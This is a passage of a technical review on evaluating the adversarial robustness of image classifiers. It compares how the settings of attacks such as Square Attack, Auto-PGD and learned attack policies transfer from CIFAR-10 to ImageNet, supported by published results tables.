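They also tried two defences that smooth the image, JPEG compression and total variance minimisation. With these defences, accuracy was generally higher on larger images under small budgets but fell faster as the budget grew. Smoothing a tiny picture destroys features the network needs, whereas a large picture can lose some detail and stay recognisable. At 8/255 and above, accuracy was very low on 224-pixel ImageNet pictures with JPEG compression.

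*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) also found that lower resolutions gave higher accuracy, in this case under random Gaussian noise. It tested ResNet-50 on five datasets of pets, birds, cars, aircraft and general objects, and errors tended to fall with the square of the reduction in resolution. The paper's theory treats a lower resolution as stronger downsampling, which averages noise away. Kumar and colleagues found the opposite when they shrank CIFAR-10, but they added the noise after shrinking the images, so downsampling could not average it away. Neither result transfers directly to attacks, because an attacker can choose a pattern that survives averaging.

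### Larger inputs for a network that is already trained

Singh, Croce and Hein tested whether detail or the attacker's freedom matters more for the robustness of strong adversarially trained ImageNet models. They trained eight models at 224×224 and tested them, without retraining, at sizes from 192 to 384. Every model was most robust at 256 or 288 pixels, with gains of 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points over 224.

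They tested the largest convolutional model over several ℓ∞ budgets. The last two rows of the table follow from their accuracy figures.

| Test resolution | 192 | 224 | 256 | 288 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 74.1% | 75.9% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Robust accuracy, 2/255 | 64.6% | 66.9% | 67.9% | 68.6% | 68.4% |
| Robust accuracy, 4/255 | 53.0% | 56.1% | 57.3% | 57.2% | 56.6% |
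| Robust accuracy, 6/255 | 41.0% | 43.8% | 44.4% | 44.5% | 43.0% |
| Robust accuracy, 8/255 | 29.5% | 30.4% | 31.0% | 29.8% | 27.9% |
| Attack success rate, 4/255 | 28.5% | 26.1% | 25.5% | 26.4% | 26.7% |
| Attack success rate, 8/255 | 60.2% | 59.9% | 59.7% | 61.6% | 63.9% |

At a budget of 4/255, going from 224 to 256 pixels raised robust accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3%. More than half of this gain comes from better clean accuracy, since the attack success rate fell by only 0.6 points. At 8/255, going from 224 to 320 pixels lowered robust accuracy from 30.4% to 27.9% even though clean accuracy rose, so the attacker's extra freedom outweighed the gain in clean accuracy. Singh's team likewise concludes that, at high resolution, a larger budget strengthens the attack faster than clean accuracy can compensate.

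Part of the benefit of larger inputs may come from object size rather than detail. Networks usually train on random crops that make objects look bigger than they do in test images, so slightly enlarging a test image can bring objects back to the size they had in training. That would help explain why the best resolution was only a little above 224. The range is also narrow, with the side length growing by a factor of 1.43 from 224 to 320 pixels, compared with 6.25 in the experiments of Malekzadeh Goradel's team.

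For ℓ2 attacks, Singh and colleagues increased the budget in proportion to the side length, from 2 at 224 pixels to 3.4 at 384, so that the attack would at least not get weaker. They described comparisons across resolutions as non-trivial for both ℓ2 and ℓ1, because a larger total budget also lets the attacker change a few pixels by a larger amount.

With the scaled budget, higher resolution brought marginal gains. But models that begin with a few overlapping convolution layers, instead of cutting the image into separate patches, kept very stable robust accuracy even at much higher resolutions. These tests used 1,000 images and a lighter attack than the one used for the main results.

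For those models, the same change per pixel was therefore about equally difficult at every image size. The adversarially trained networks for enlarged digits behaved the same way, while the Food-30 networks tolerated less change per pixel as images grew. Training may explain the difference, because Singh's models trained with an ℓ∞ budget, which permits the same change per value at any size, while the Food-30 networks trained against an attack that probably made smaller changes per pixel in larger images. Repeating the Food-30 experiment with a training attack scaled to the side length would test this.

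## Attack settings chosen by hand on one dataset and used on another

An attacker who has converted the perturbation budget still has to choose the attack's other settings, such as its step size, patch size and query limit. A value that worked at 32×32 may have a quite different effect at 224×224. The table shows typical settings for CIFAR-10 and the effect each would have on ImageNet if copied unchanged.

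| Kind of setting | Example on CIFAR-10 | Copied unchanged to 224×224 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in pixels | square patch 18 pixels wide | covers 0.6% of the image instead of 32% |
| Share of the image | square patch covering 30% | becomes 123 pixels wide and still covers 30% |
| Step size as a plain number | ℓ2 step of 0.1 with a budget of 0.5 | takes 30 steps to reach a budget of 3, instead of 5 |
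| Step size tied to the budget | a quarter of ε | takes 4 steps at any budget |
| Noise per value | standard deviation of 0.01 | ℓ2 length rises from 0.55 to 3.9 |
| Query limit | 5,000 queries | one query per 30 image values, instead of 1.6 queries per value |

Lengths in pixels usually have to grow with the image. For example, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) includes a comparison with SimBA-DCT, a score-based attack that adds wave patterns to an image, run with the settings recommended for each network. These were 28 frequencies and a stride of 7 for ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 38 frequencies and a stride of 9 for Inception v3. Both settings rise by about a third, as does the side length of the input image, from 224 to 299 pixels.

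However, convolutional networks read an image through filters that are only a few pixels wide, even on large images. A length that suits the filters may therefore need to stay the same in pixels as the image size changes. Square Attack starts from vertical stripes one pixel wide on every dataset, because its designers found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to them. Widening the stripes to seven pixels for ImageNet would preserve their width relative to the image, but they might not have the same effect on the filters.

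### How Square Attack works

The ℓ∞ version of Square Attack works as follows:

1. Cover the image with one-pixel stripes, shifting each colour channel of each stripe up or down by ε at random.
2. Take the current square width from a timetable and pick a random position.
3. For each colour channel, pick a direction at random and set the change inside the square to +ε or −ε, clipping any value that leaves the valid range.
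4. Query the model. Keep the new square if it lowers the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class. Otherwise undo it.
5. Stop when the margin falls below zero, or when the queries run out.

Every attempt therefore uses almost the whole budget. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average, while a version that changed the same number of scattered pixels needed 339. Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the advantage to the network's filters, because among shapes of a given area, a square has the most positions where a filter fits entirely inside.

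In an image w pixels wide, the square's side is w√p, rounded to the nearest pixel, where p is the share of the image's area that the square covers. The attacker chooses the starting p. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack halves p after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, and it rescales these counts for other limits. After eight halvings, the side is a sixteenth of its original length.

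The CIFAR-10 default of 0.3 gives a square 32 × √0.3 ≈ 18 pixels wide. The ImageNet default of 0.05 gives a square 224 × √0.05 ≈ 50 pixels wide, which is larger in pixels but covers a much smaller part of the image.

If the two values were swapped, a starting value of 0.05 on CIFAR-10 would give a square 7 pixels wide that shrinks to a single pixel by query 2,000, so the remaining 8,000 queries would each change only a single pixel. On ImageNet, a starting value of 0.3 would give a square 123 pixels wide that never gets narrower than 8 pixels, so the attack could not adjust finer details.

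The published starting shares do not simply follow image size:

| Target of the ℓ∞ attack | Starting share | Width of first square |
|---|---|---|
| Robust MNIST models, according to the main text | 0.8 | 25 of 28 pixels |
| MNIST models, according to the supplement | 0.3 | 15 of 28 |
| CIFAR-10 models | 0.3 | 18 of 32 |
| Undefended ImageNet models | 0.05 | 50 of 224 |
| Undefended Inception v3, targeted attack | 0.01 | 30 of 299 |
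| ImageNet model with a defence that averages predictions | 0.3 | 123, if the input is 224 |

The main text and the supplement give different settings for MNIST, so anyone copying the setting has to guess which is right. The evidence for the ImageNet value of 0.05 is also weaker than its wide use suggests. Andriushchenko's team tried ten starting shares from 0.0125 to 0.4 on the ordinary ResNet-50. All ten fooled the network on every image, and none needed more than 140 queries on average. The value 0.05 was the best of several good choices on a network that is easy to fool, so there is little reason to expect it to suit a robust one.

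### Starting at 0.05 or 0.8 on robust ImageNet models

Yatsura and colleagues tested this while looking for baselines for their learned version of the attack. They compared the original schedule with AutoAttack's, which starts p at 0.8 on every dataset. AutoAttack allows 5,000 queries but halves p at the points set for a 10,000-query run, so it makes only six of the eight halvings. The table shows the accuracy of two adversarially trained ImageNet networks at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

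| Network and starting share | No attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 0.05 | 52.5% | 50.6% | 48.1% | 43.9% | 40.3% |
| ResNet-18, 0.8 | 52.5% | 45.2% | 43.5% | 41.0% | 39.0% |
| ResNet-50, 0.05 | 63.4% | 59.8% | 57.2% | 52.9% | 48.6% |
| ResNet-50, 0.8 | 63.4% | 54.6% | 52.8% | 50.3% | 48.1% |

With 500 queries, the value recommended for ImageNet lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only about 2 percentage points, while AutoAttack's schedule lowered it by about 7. A researcher using the recommended value with so few queries would overestimate this network's robustness by at least 5 points. With 5,000 queries, the gap shrinks to 1.3 points, about the standard error of each figure.

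The two timetables differ in how fast the squares shrink as well as in the starting share. The original fits all eight halvings into the attacker's query limit, so its squares shrink quickly in a 500-query attack. After 150 queries they are 9 pixels wide, compared with 100 in AutoAttack's version, and by the end they are 3 pixels wide, compared with 71. Some of the 5-point gap may therefore come from shrinking too fast rather than from starting too small.

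It is unclear whether the best value depends on resolution or on the type of model. Yatsura's team ran the same comparison on 16 robust CIFAR-10 models, where the original schedule starts at 0.3. On all 16, AutoAttack's schedule gave lower accuracy than the original at 500 queries, by 1.2 points on average, but higher accuracy at 5,000 queries, by 1.7 points on average. Large squares that shrink slowly therefore help at both resolutions when queries are scarce. The same reversal appeared on two models for CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes.

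Changing the norm changed which timetable was better. On five CIFAR-10 models trained to resist ℓ2 attacks, AutoAttack's timetable was better at every query limit tested, including 5,000. The best timetable can therefore differ between two attacks on images of the same size.

The designers' choices also suggest that the right setting depends more on the model than on the dataset. They used 0.05 for undefended ImageNet networks but went back to 0.3 for the defence that averages predictions, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. At 0.3, the attack cut the defence's accuracy to 15.8% on CIFAR-10 and 0.4% on ImageNet, compared with 88.4% and 76.1% under PGD.

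The type of model probably matters more than the resolution, perhaps because robust networks respond less to fine patterns and more to large areas of colour. But none of these experiments varied the two separately. Separating their effects would require testing the same range of starting shares on defended and undefended networks at both image sizes, with the rest of the schedule fixed.

### Step sizes in different norms

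In gradient attacks, the norm determines whether the number of pixels affects how far a step moves each value. An ℓ∞ PGD step moves every value by the full step size α at any resolution. An ℓ2 step has a total length of α, so a typical value moves by α/√d, where d is the number of input values. If the attacker multiplies the ℓ2 budget ε by 7 to keep the change per pixel equal, α has to grow by 7 as well. A rule such as α = ε/4 scales the step size with the budget automatically in either norm.

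Some attacks follow the raw gradient, without taking its sign or scaling it to a fixed length, so the right step size depends on how large the gradient is. According to the theory of Simon-Gabriel's team, a typical gradient entry shrinks as 1/√d, so a raw step would have to be seven times larger on ImageNet to move each value equally far. The gradient's size also depends on the scale of the model's scores. Multiplying every score by ten changes no label, but it makes the gradient of the margin ten times as large.

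Huang and Zhang (2019) tuned several attacks on three datasets and published the resulting settings in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding*. One attack, NES, estimates the gradient from the model's scores on randomly altered copies of the image and follows the raw estimate. AutoZOOM also estimates a gradient, but searches a compressed space. A third attack runs a white-box attack on a substitute network and starts NES from the result.

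| Tuned learning rate | MNIST, undefended | CIFAR-10, defended | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| AutoZOOM | 5 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| White-box attack on the substitute | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

These rates show no steady trend with resolution. Between the two defended columns, the NES rate doubles as images get larger, while the AutoZOOM rate falls to a quarter of its value. The white-box rate is the same in both columns but a tenth as large for undefended ImageNet networks. The best NES and white-box rates on ImageNet also depended on the attacker's goal, and were half as large for targeted attacks as for untargeted ones.

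The white-box rate on MNIST is five times the rate on undefended ImageNet networks, but the MNIST budget ε was also much larger, at 0.2 compared with 0.03125. As a share of ε, the two rates are closer, at 0.25 for MNIST and 0.32 for ImageNet. Using the MNIST share on ImageNet would therefore have given a rate close to the tuned value, whereas copying the MNIST rate itself would have given one five times too large.

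### Noise and query limits

The noise in NES's gradient estimates is a further complication. Huang and Zhang used 20 altered copies of the input per estimate on every dataset. With b copies of a d-dimensional input and ideal sampling, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(b/(b + d)), where 1 means a perfect match. For b = 20, this is 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and 0.012 on ImageNet. An attacker on ImageNet would need 49 times as many copies to estimate the gradient as accurately as on CIFAR-10.

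Query limits need not also grow by a factor of 49 under an ℓ∞ budget. A step that moves every value by a fixed amount has an ℓ2 length proportional to √d, which offsets the lower accuracy of the gradient estimate. If the gradient's length stays the same, each step raises the loss by about as much on a large image as on a small one. If the ℓ2 budget stays fixed instead, the step does not lengthen with d, so it raises the loss only one-seventh as much on ImageNet.

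NES needed on average between 872 and 1,255 queries to fool each of four undefended ImageNet networks, and between 1,183 and 5,428 for each of three MNIST networks, even though MNIST images have only 784 values and the budget was larger. These averages include a penalty for failed attacks, which raises some of the MNIST figures. The number of copies per estimate mattered little on one ImageNet network, where using 10 to 50 copies gave averages between 1,235 and 1,639 queries.

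The model affects the number of queries too. Zheng and colleagues, whose BlackboxBench covers 29 query-based attacks, found that images far from a model's decision boundary take more queries to attack. They also found the newer ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 more resistant to these attacks than ResNet-50 and VGG-19.

Against robust models, the same number of queries seems to achieve less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 5,000 queries on every dataset and also ran three white-box attacks. Their results include a CIFAR-10 network and an ImageNet network, both from Engstrom and colleagues.

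| ℓ∞ results for Engstrom's networks | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 87.0% | 63.4% |
| Accuracy under Square Attack | 58.1% | 46.8% |
| Accuracy under all four attacks | 49.3% | 27.6% |
| Square Attack's share of the successes | 77% | 46% |

Of the images on which at least one of the four attacks succeeds, Square Attack alone succeeds on about three quarters for CIFAR-10 and less than half for ImageNet. The budget per pixel was smaller on ImageNet, which may explain part of the difference. Someone who relied on this attack alone would overestimate the ImageNet network's robustness by 19 points and the CIFAR-10 network's by 9.

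Two of the attacks in AutoAttack also use a fixed number of target classes, aiming in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of 999 on ImageNet, so the attacks could fail on an image where only targeting a less likely class would work. Even so, targeting nine classes worked better on Engstrom's ImageNet network than an untargeted attack with the same loss and five random restarts, leaving 27.7% accuracy instead of 32.0%.

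### Steps that adapt during the attack

Auto-PGD, Croce and Hein's replacement for ordinary PGD, removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with a step of 2ε, wide enough to cross the whole permitted range of a value at once. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move. At fixed checkpoints the attack halves the step if either condition holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
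- The attack left the step size alone at the last checkpoint, and the best loss so far has not improved since.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best image it has found and searches around it. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the step size can shrink from 2ε to as little as ε/128. It shrinks only when the search stops making good progress. Square Attack instead shrinks its squares on a fixed schedule, whether or not the current size is still working.

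Auto-PGD's constants, such as the 75% threshold and the checkpoint times, were also chosen by hand. But because they are ratios and none refers to pixels, Auto-PGD can use the same constants at any resolution and with any budget, though they may not be the best choice everywhere.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. The six versions used fixed step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Of these six, the version with momentum and a step size of ε/4 most often gave the lowest accuracy.

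| Loss the attack maximises | Average accuracy, best fixed version | Average accuracy, Auto-PGD | Models where Auto-PGD beat all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% | 32 of 43 |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% | 37 of 43 |
| Margin, rescaled | 50.47% | 48.53% | 35 of 43 |

The adaptive step lowered measured robustness by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Changing the loss had a larger effect. With Auto-PGD, switching from cross-entropy to the rescaled margin lowered average measured robustness by 5.5 points. The rescaled margin divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so the scale of a model's scores doesn't affect it.

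Auto-PGD did worse than a fixed step mainly on models where the extreme step of 2ε was best. These models had defences that hide or distort the gradient, and a search that narrows gradually works poorly against them. Nearly all of the 43 models were for MNIST or CIFAR, so the evidence comes mostly from small images. The case for using the same constants on ImageNet depends more on how they scale than on many ImageNet tests.

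### Tuning an attack for each model

*HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) tunes the attack automatically for each model rather than by hand. It starts from the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which searches for the smallest change that fools the model on each image, so one run gives robust accuracy at every budget.

Their program tries 12 combinations of loss, update rule and step-size schedule, with 32 trials for each. The first eight trials use settings spread across the allowed ranges. Before each later trial, a statistical model predicts which settings should give the smallest median change, and the program tries those. The team tuned the settings on one set of images and measured the results on 1,000 different images.

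| | 9 robust CIFAR-10 models | 3 robust ImageNet models |
|---|---|---|
| Default learning rate | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tuned rates, top three combinations per model | 0.03 to 0.30 | 0.02 to 10 |
| Drop in robust accuracy, default to top combination | 1.9 to 3.9 points | 1.9 to 2.6 points |

Tuning made about as much difference on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, so the default does not seem especially unsuited to larger images. But the tuned rates vary so widely within ImageNet that no single value could match them all. With the same loss, update rule and schedule, the best rate was 0.083 for one network and 10, the top of the allowed range, for another.

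The two attacks probably behave more alike than the 120-fold difference suggests. When a step is much larger than the permitted change, the attack cuts it back to that limit, so learning rates of 1 and 10 can have similar effects for much of a run. The drops in accuracy also reflect more than the learning rate, because the program could change the loss and update rule too. On CIFAR-10, the top combination for six of the nine models kept the default update rule and schedule but replaced the margin loss with the rescaled one.

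The gain over Auto-PGD, which needs no tuning, was smaller. On the three ImageNet models, the tuned attack lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 1.1 points more than the better of two Auto-PGD versions, a difference of 5 to 11 images out of 1,000. On CIFAR-10, the top combination beat Auto-PGD on four models, tied on one and lost on four. Mura and colleagues report wins on seven of the nine, but they tested three combinations on each model and counted only the best one.

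Tuning one combination took 263 seconds on a batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 7.5 seconds for a single attack. At that rate, tuning all 12 combinations would take about 53 minutes per model. The search has to start again for each model, because the best settings for one may not suit another, even on the same dataset.

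## Attack policies that learn, from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

A learned attack policy could remove the need to retune an attack for every model. A researcher would train the policy once on small images, where each attack takes little compute, and it would then adjust the settings during every later attack. Careful design can guarantee that the policy's inputs and outputs make sense for the larger images in ImageNet, but the policy must also make good choices there, and only experiments can show whether it does.

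### How Meta Square Attack picks its squares

Meta Square Attack is Yatsura and colleagues' learned version of Square Attack. It has the small neural network that sets the width of the next square, and a second one that sets how often the attack uses each of eight colours, the possible combinations of +ε and −ε in the three colour channels. As in the original, the attack starts with stripes and places the squares at random.

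After t queries, the size network's inputs for elapsed time and recent success are

time = log₂(t/5,000 + 1)

Rₜ = γ · Rₜ₋₁ + (1 − γ) · rₜ/0.25

Here rₜ is 1 if the latest square raised the loss and 0 if it did not, and γ controls how quickly older results fade. R starts at 1 and stays near 1 as long as about a quarter of the squares succeed. The network turns the two inputs into a single number z, which the attack converts into a width in pixels:

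width = 1 + (s − 1) / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where s is the largest width that fits in the image. If the fraction 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is 0.25, the square is about 9 pixels wide on CIFAR-10 and about 57 pixels wide on ImageNet at 224×224. It covers 6% to 8% of the image in both cases.

The colour network works in a similar way. It runs once for each colour, using the elapsed time and that colour's success rate. Every colour has a minimum probability so that the attack keeps trying all eight.

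Neither network takes pixels, class labels or the budget ε as input, so both can run on images of any size and datasets with any number of classes. Each has two hidden layers of ten neurons and only 151 parameters, which leaves little capacity to memorise anything specific to CIFAR-10.

Yatsura's team trained both networks on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, using 1,000 images and attacks of 1,000 queries. Training required that model's gradients, but the finished attack uses only scores. A square's width is a whole number, so the loss has no useful gradient with respect to it. During training, the team therefore gave each square a partly coloured edge that could grow smoothly. They trained the networks to maximise the loss increase from the next square alone, because gradients through a thousand random steps would have been too noisy, and they acknowledge that this makes the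 policy short-sighted.

The trained size network shrinks the squares over time, as the hand-made timetables do, but more slowly when many squares succeed. To test how well it adapts, the team invented hidden timetables and simulated attacks on them. Squares no wider than the timetable's current value succeeded 40% of the time, and wider ones 10%. The network followed these timetables reasonably well, although nothing in its training resembled them. Against one robust model, the colour network chose black about 18% of the time and white about as often, compared with 12.5% for each colour if the choice were random.

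The width formula only ensures that the result is a share of the image. A low success rate might still call for a different response on a large image than on a small one.

### The same policy on ImageNet

Yatsura and colleagues ran the trained networks unchanged on other datasets. The table compares Meta Square Attack with the better of two hand-designed schedules, the original and AutoAttack's. It shows how many percentage points lower robust accuracy was under Meta Square Attack.

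| Adversarially trained models | 500 queries | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of 16 | 4.3 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-100, first model | 3.5 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, second model | 4.9 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, with a budget of 4/255 and 5,000 queries, the learned policy reduced accuracy to 45.8%, compared with 48.1% for the better timetable. That is a real improvement for a black-box attack, but the full AutoAttack reduces the same network's accuracy much further, to 27.6%.

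Going from ten classes to a hundred at the same resolution barely changed the learned policy's benefit. On ImageNet the benefit was smaller with few queries but did not shrink with more. This may be because attacks on CIFAR-10 can lower accuracy little further after 5,000 queries, whereas on ImageNet accuracy is still far above the lowest level that stronger attacks reach. The policy was trained on attacks that stopped at 1,000 queries, so it had never received the time values in the last four-fifths of a 5,000-query attack.

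The standard errors on ImageNet are 0.9 to 1.5 points, about ten times those on CIFAR-10 and large relative to a 2-point gain. Drawing a new set of 1,000 images for each of the three runs would by itself produce an error of about 0.9 points. If the images were drawn this way, and all the attacks in a run used the same images, the standard errors overstate the uncertainty in the comparison between attacks. The learned policy also did better in all eight ImageNet comparisons in the table, although these are not independent.

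Nearly all the benefit came from the size network. When the team removed the colour network and picked colours at random, accuracy on the two ImageNet models rose by at most half a point.

The gains looked much larger on undefended ImageNet networks, at least for targeted attacks. These tests used a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The table gives the accuracy left after 2,500 queries. For targeted attacks, this is the share of all images that the network initially classified correctly and that the attack failed to move to the target class.

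| Undefended network | Untargeted, original timetable | Untargeted, learned | Targeted, original timetable | Targeted, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 62.5% | 27.8% |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 51.5% | 16.5% |
| Inception v3 | 2.3% | 2.6% | 70.9% | 60.1% |

The ResNet-50 classified 77.3% of the images correctly before the attack, so the targeted success rate rose from 19% to 64%.

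This comparison probably overstates the learned policy's advantage, because the only alternative was the original schedule, which starts targeted attacks with squares covering 1% of the image. On the two robust ImageNet networks, the policy beat the original schedule by 7.3 points at 500 queries but AutoAttack's schedule by only about 2. A better hand-designed schedule might have closed much of the gap in this comparison too.

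The learned policy did worse than the timetable only on Inception v3, in untargeted attacks. It left the network with 2.6% accuracy after 2,500 queries, against 2.3% for the timetable, and 1.3% after 5,000, against 1.0%. Each gap is three images out of 1,000, too few to mean much. Input size probably doesn't explain the gaps, even though Inception v3 has the largest input of the three networks, because the policy beat the timetable in every targeted comparison on that network and was well ahead in untargeted attacks at 500 queries.

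### An attack that works in fractions

Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *RLGPA*, built a learned policy for a decision-based attack that tries to change as few values as possible. The attack starts from a misclassified image and restores values to their originals for as long as the wrong label survives. The policy chooses how to go about this:

1. Choose one of seven actions. Each specifies an order for the restorations and a group size.
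2. Divide all the values that are still altered into groups of that size.
3. Restore up to 32 groups in turn, with one query for each. Keep a restoration if the image still has the wrong label, or the target label in a targeted attack, and otherwise undo it.
4. Record how many values the action restored, and choose again.

There are three possible orders. "Primary" starts with the values that the attack changed least. "Safe" forms random groups and starts with those with the largest average change. "Memory" starts with groups whose members were most often part of successful restorations earlier in the same attack.

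The group size is a fraction of what remains:

group size = L · ρ / κ, rounded up

L is the number of values still altered, ρ is the erase ratio (fixed, 0.002 by default), and κ is 0.5 for coarse groups, 1 for base groups and 2 for fine ones. If every value differs at the start, a base group contains 7 values on CIFAR-10 and 302 on ImageNet, about 0.2% of the total in both cases.

A neural network called a deep Q-network estimates the future reward of each action and uses these estimates to choose one. Its 56 inputs describe the progress of the attack, such as the share of the changes that remain, the share of the query limit left and how well each action has done recently. As in Meta Square Attack, none of the inputs describes the picture, so a network trained on CIFAR-10 could run on ImageNet without modification.

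Zhou and colleagues say that the seven actions therefore have the same meaning at both resolutions. This is true for most of an attack, but not towards the end, because a group cannot contain less than one value. With ρ at 0.002, base groups shrink to a single value once 500 altered values remain, which is 16% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.3% of an ImageNet one. An attack counts as "late" in the network's inputs once no more than 8% of the original changes remain. This leaves at most 246 values on CIFAR-10, which a base action restores one at a time, but can leave 12,042 on ImageNet, which it restores 25 at a time. The same input and action can thus correspond to quite different situations on the two datasets.

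### Where the frozen tests were

Zhou's team tested whether the policy learns anything reusable by training it on some CIFAR-10 images, freezing it and running it on 20 others. The attacks were targeted, ran against a ResNet-18 and used 2,000 queries each. Before any training, they ended with a median of 165 altered values. After training on 40 images, the median was 23 and the results were better on all 20 test images. Training on 120 images lowered the median to 21.5.

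The starting figure of 165 makes the improvement look larger than it was. An untrained network that always follows its own estimates can settle on a bad action for no reason except its random initial weights. Across five sets of initial weights the results varied enormously, and the best reached a median of 29 with no training at all. A comparison on 100 other CIFAR-10 images included simpler ways of choosing actions:

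| How the attack chose its actions | Images with at most 1% of values altered | Mean number of altered values |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, still learning | 59% | 35.6 |
| Learned on 120 other images, then frozen | 58% | 29.6 |
| Always Memory with base groups | 57% | 33.7 |
| Fixed schedule | 50% | 33.5 |
| Random action each time | 46% | 38.0 |
| Untrained network | 21% | 112.3 |

On this dataset, the policy did significantly better than random choice but not significantly better than always choosing the same action. Letting it choose the group scale did not help significantly either, since a fixed or random scale worked about as well. The network does use its inputs, because it chose actions less accurately when the team scrambled or removed those inputs.

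By altering at most 0.5% of an image's values, the attack reached the target label on 75.5% of ImageNet images for a ResNet-50 and 73.0% for a vision transformer. SparseEvo, an earlier attack that evolves a pattern of changes to keep, succeeded on 29.0% and 15.5% with the same 20,000 queries. The attack's network kept learning from one image to the next throughout the ImageNet runs, and all the tests with a frozen network used CIFAR-10. The ImageNet results therefore support the attack's design and settings, but they don't show whether a policy learned on small images works on large ones.

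Transferring a learned attack policy from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet could save many queries if it worked. Learning from 40 images takes up to 80,000 queries at the CIFAR-10 query limit and up to 800,000 at the ImageNet limit.

### An erase ratio that suits only one dataset

The erase ratio is a setting, not part of the learned policy, and Zhou and colleagues tested the same four ratios on both datasets. The table shows the median share of input values still altered at the end of a targeted attack, so lower is better. The CIFAR-10 shares are the published counts divided by 3,072, the number of values in each image.

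| Erase ratio ρ | CIFAR-10, 2,000 queries | ImageNet, 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.0029 |
| 0.002 | 0.0080 | 0.0030 |
| 0.005 | 0.0081 | 0.0035 |
| 0.01 | 0.0075 | 0.020 |

On CIFAR-10, a ratio of 0.01 has the lowest median of the four, though its lead over 0.002 is not statistically significant. A researcher who tuned the ratio on CIFAR-10 alone could easily have picked 0.01. On ImageNet, that ratio leaves about 3,000 altered values, compared with about 450 for 0.002.

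The likely reason is the minimum group size. At a ratio of 0.01, base groups on CIFAR-10 shrink to single values once 100 values remain, and the attack then has plenty of queries left to test them one at a time. On ImageNet, with 3,000 values remaining, a base group still contains 30 values and a fine group 15. The attack has to undo a restoration if the group contains even one value it needs. If it needed a random 30% of the remaining values, restoring a group of 15 would succeed about once in 210 attempts, and restoring a group of 30 would almost never succeed. With a ratio of 0.002, the base and fine groups at the same point contain 6 and 3 values, and restoring them would succeed 12% and 34% of the time.

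The lowest ratio, 0.001, has the opposite problem. It works as well as any on ImageNet but poorly on CIFAR-10, probably because of the query limit. Using base groups, the attack needs about 850 queries to go from 3,072 altered values to 1,000, even if every restoration succeeds. That leaves about 1,150 queries to test 1,000 values one at a time, so a modest number of failures uses up the limit. On ImageNet, going from 150,528 values to 1,000 takes fewer than 5,000 of the 20,000 queries, because each step removes a fixed fraction of the values and so removes many while the total is large.

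Expressing a setting as a fraction was therefore not enough to make it transfer. The smallest possible group is one value at any resolution, and ImageNet images have 49 times as many values, while the query limit was only ten times as high. However, the default of 0.002 happens to suit both datasets. Other settings matter less. For example, varying the network's learning rate eightfold on ImageNet hardly affected the result.

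### Attacks that learn again for each dataset or image

Policies that take the image itself as input are harder to transfer. In *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a network to generate a perturbation from an image and random noise. Another attack, such as Square Attack, then starts from this perturbation. The method takes four steps to improve the generator on each training image separately, then moves the shared weights part of the way towards the improved versions. The aim is a generator that can adapt to any new image in a few steps.

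They trained one generator on CIFAR-10 and another on ten ImageNet classes. The ImageNet generator works on a version of the image reduced from 224×224 to 28×28, which keeps only coarse patterns. The table shows how much each generator reduced the average number of queries in untargeted Square Attacks on four networks.

| Generator trained on | Attacked models trained on | Reduction in mean queries |
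|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 5.5 to 5.9 times |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 1.6 to 2.3 times |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | 1.7 to 3.3 times |
| ImageNet | OpenImage, another photograph collection | 1.3 to 1.7 times |

The CIFAR-10 generator loses more than half of its benefit on CIFAR-100, though the image size is the same. Meta Square Attack lost almost nothing in the same transfer, which fits the idea that a policy without access to the image transfers more easily. The two results are not strictly comparable, because Yin's generator also depends on a substitute model, which was trained on the wrong classes in the CIFAR-100 test. Yin's team also kept adapting both the generator and the substitute during these attacks, so the policy was not frozen. Neither test went from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

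Training specifically for ImageNet did not raise the benefit to the CIFAR-10 level. The gap was even wider in targeted attacks, with reductions of 4.7 to 7.3 times on CIFAR-10 and only 1.2 to 1.5 times on ImageNet. A transferred policy could therefore do poorly on ImageNet because learning helps less there, regardless of how the policy was trained.

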